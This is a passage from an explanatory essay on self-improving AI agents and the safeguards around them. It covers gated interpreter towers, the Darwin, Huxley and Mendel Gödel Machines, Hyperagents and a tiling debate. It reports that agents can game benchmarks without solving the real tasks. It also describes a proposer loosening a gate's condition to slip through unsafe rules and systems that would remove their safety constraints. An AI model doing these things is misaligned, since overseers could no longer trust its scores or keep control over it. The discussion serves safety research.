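The interpreter can itself run on another interpreter, and so on upwards. Amin puts the user's program at level 0. Level 1 is the interpreter that runs it, level 2 is the interpreter that runs level 1, and there is a gate between each level and the next. The gate between levels 0 and 1 applies a condition stored as data at level 1. A program can propose a change to this condition, but the proposal has to pass the gate between levels 1 and 2, which applies a condition stored at level 2. That condition can change only through the gate above it.

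The Lean kernel stays the same throughout, and Amin describes it as the only part that remains trusted. But users also rely on the higher conditions being strict enough to protect the lower ones. Suppose the condition at level 2 allowed any well-formed condition to replace the one at level 1. A proposer could first replace "conservative extension" with "anything goes" and then submit the doubling rule, and even a flawless kernel would pass both proposals.

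Amin leaves the theory of such towers largely open. Unanswered questions include how the proof theory of repeated reflection, which Feferman studied for arithmetic, applies to them, and which systems and gates can never work together.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is usually impossible to prove that a change to a modern AI system will help. A new tool may look useful but confuse the language model that uses it. Their program therefore tries each change and measures the result.

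It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model never changes. In each of 80 rounds, the program does the following:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes one new feature, and edits its own code to add it.
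3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agents' score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that require changes to existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several languages. Typical improvements were an editing tool that replaces a single passage instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and uses a model to choose the best. The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the final agent solved 59.5%.

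Keeping the weaker agents was important because a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent. Twice in that line, a new version scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier agent.

Zhang and colleagues state that a key assumption of the program is that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at improving its own code. They call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" as a sign of progress, and report that an agent can raise its score by gaming the measure without solving the underlying problem.

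The assumption turned out to be rather weak. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared the scores of agents with the best results that their descendants achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the measure that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses. Their own system rates an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants so far, which gave a correlation of 0.778. (These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the gap is much smaller, at 0.406 against 0.512.)

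Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how good an agent's best descendant would be is enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts, every test can be repeated under the same conditions, proofs require no resources, and each rewrite uses one unit of a fixed budget. The real system has only an estimate from past tests, so the theorem explains the choice of measure but does not show that the system's decisions are optimal.

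*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., August 2026) changes the evidence that an agent sees before it edits its code. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt. This system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, before and after | Polyglot, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | 20.0% → 50.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
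| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | 40.0% → 56.7% | 20.3% → 30.5% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | 68.3% → 78.3% | 50.8% → 93.2% |

The systems used different language models and different selections of tasks, so the table isn't a ranking. The newest system started at a higher SWE-bench score than the Darwin Gödel Machine ever reached, probably because its language model was much better. In a direct comparison using the same model, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% on SWE-bench and 77.9% on Polyglot. The SWE-bench difference is 3 tasks out of 60, but the Polyglot difference is too large to dismiss. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent that the Mendel Gödel Machine developed for Polyglot solved 96.9% of the full benchmark.

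### Keeping the top level fixed

In November 2024, Demski invited people to work on tiling in the post *Seeking Collaborators*. One reader asked whether the Löbian obstacle was worth trying to overcome. The reader preferred research that assumes some "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, as long as the AI below it can still become very powerful. The reader said that current deep learning fits this description, and that it might be easier to show that such a system ends up with desirable properties.

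Demski replied, "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling." He wrote that probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He would rather prove safety properties of the whole system than have the system prove that each action is safe. He would then show that those properties tile under reasonable assumptions and check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

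This answers the question about Löb's theorem, but not really the proposal to keep one level fixed. The post addresses that proposal more directly, arguing that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, we are "effectively in a fight with it" and have to make sure that it never gets the chance. Demski therefore thinks it wise to build constraints that the system would choose to keep, even if nobody plans to let it modify itself.

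A participant in the thread later asked how anyone could be confident that a system with a fixed top level was not fully improving itself. Nobody knows what algorithm a trained system has learned, so it might contain an inner agent with its own views on self-improvement. The reader thought that good enough guarantees for the whole system would also cover its parts. That may be right, but nobody in the thread knew how to get them.

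The Darwin Gödel Machine already has a fixed top level. The agents cannot edit the benchmark, the archive or the procedure that picks parents, and they run in a sandbox that cuts them off from the rest of the computer. The fixed level is therefore only as secure as the sandbox. Its designers also suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats a fixed procedure for directing improvement as a limit on self-improving programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a handwritten procedure to choose what each agent should improve, and this procedure suits coding but little else. A further level could improve the procedure, but that level would also need something to improve it. In the *Hyperagents* system, the part that proposes changes belongs to the same program as the part that does the tasks, and it can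 rewrite itself.

They compared this system with a version whose proposing part never changed. On the task of predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the full system went from 0% to a median accuracy of 71%, while the other version stayed at 0%. Part of that gain came from fixing the format of the answers, which had caused the starting agent to fail. On a task of designing rewards for a simulated robot, the full system scored 0.372 and the other version 0.213. On Polyglot, the full system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

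But the tests stayed fixed, and so did the choice of parents in the main experiments. The results are therefore evidence against fixing the part that *proposes* changes, but little evidence about fixing the part that *judges* them. Amin's design also separates the proposer from the gate. The reader's "fixed meta level" could mean either part, and fixing only the judging part seems to limit the system much less.

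### Improvements that a checker refuses

A fixed checker rejects every change that lacks a proof, including good ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that this limitation matters, because its new editing tool helped even though nobody had proved that it would. Schmidhuber plays the limitation down, arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either".

Some harmless changes can never pass Amin's gate. Suppose somebody proposes a rule that doubles every result once a background search has found a Lean proof of False. If Lean is consistent, the search never succeeds and the rule changes nothing. But proving in Lean that the rule changes nothing would amount to proving Lean's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. This rule is artificial, but the same limit applies to any change that is safe only because Lean is consistent.

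Amin's condition also preserves mistakes. If the original interpreter gave (+ 1 2) the value 4, the gate would reject the correction because it changes an existing value. Someone would first have to change the condition through the gate above.

A fixed proof searcher cannot make itself faster. Schmidhuber criticizes two earlier designs by Marcus Hutter for this limitation, because their built-in proof searchers slow them down by constant factors that are typically far greater than 10^1000. The Gödel machine can replace its searcher, but only after the original searcher has found a proof that the machine should do so.

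### Failures that tests miss

Tests have a clear advantage over proofs because they can expose a false assumption about the world. A few trials on a model of the reservoir would show that holding gate 4 open is a bad idea, regardless of the axioms. The benchmark is also independent of the agent, unlike the log of a program that checks PA's theorems by proving them in PA.

But tests cover only a finite number of cases. A program that would flood the valley in 1 situation out of 100 has a 55% chance of passing all 60 of a set of independent tests. Even a program that fails in 1 situation out of 20 passes them all about 5% of the time, so a search that tries hundreds of programs may well find one that passes by luck.

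The same kind of luck raises the scores of the agents that a search selects. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. One precaution is to use tests hidden from the search to decide which agents to keep. AIDE², a system mentioned in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

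A gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues took agents developed on Polyglot and gave them harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent scored 16.7%, the agent from the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 26.7%, and the agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 13.3%. They also warn that their method does not guarantee that an edit is correct, general or maintainable. If the tests leave out something important, such as safety, repeated selection could steadily worsen it without lowering the score.

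Tests also have to be repeatable. A coding agent that ruins a project can start again with a fresh copy, but a Gödel machine has only one lifetime, and directly measuring how much reward a strategy earns over a lifetime would use it up. Engineers can't safely test a new reservoir program on the real reservoir, because a failure could flood the valley. They can test it in a simulation, but then they rely on the simulator being accurate, much as Schmidhuber's machine relies on its axioms about the environment.
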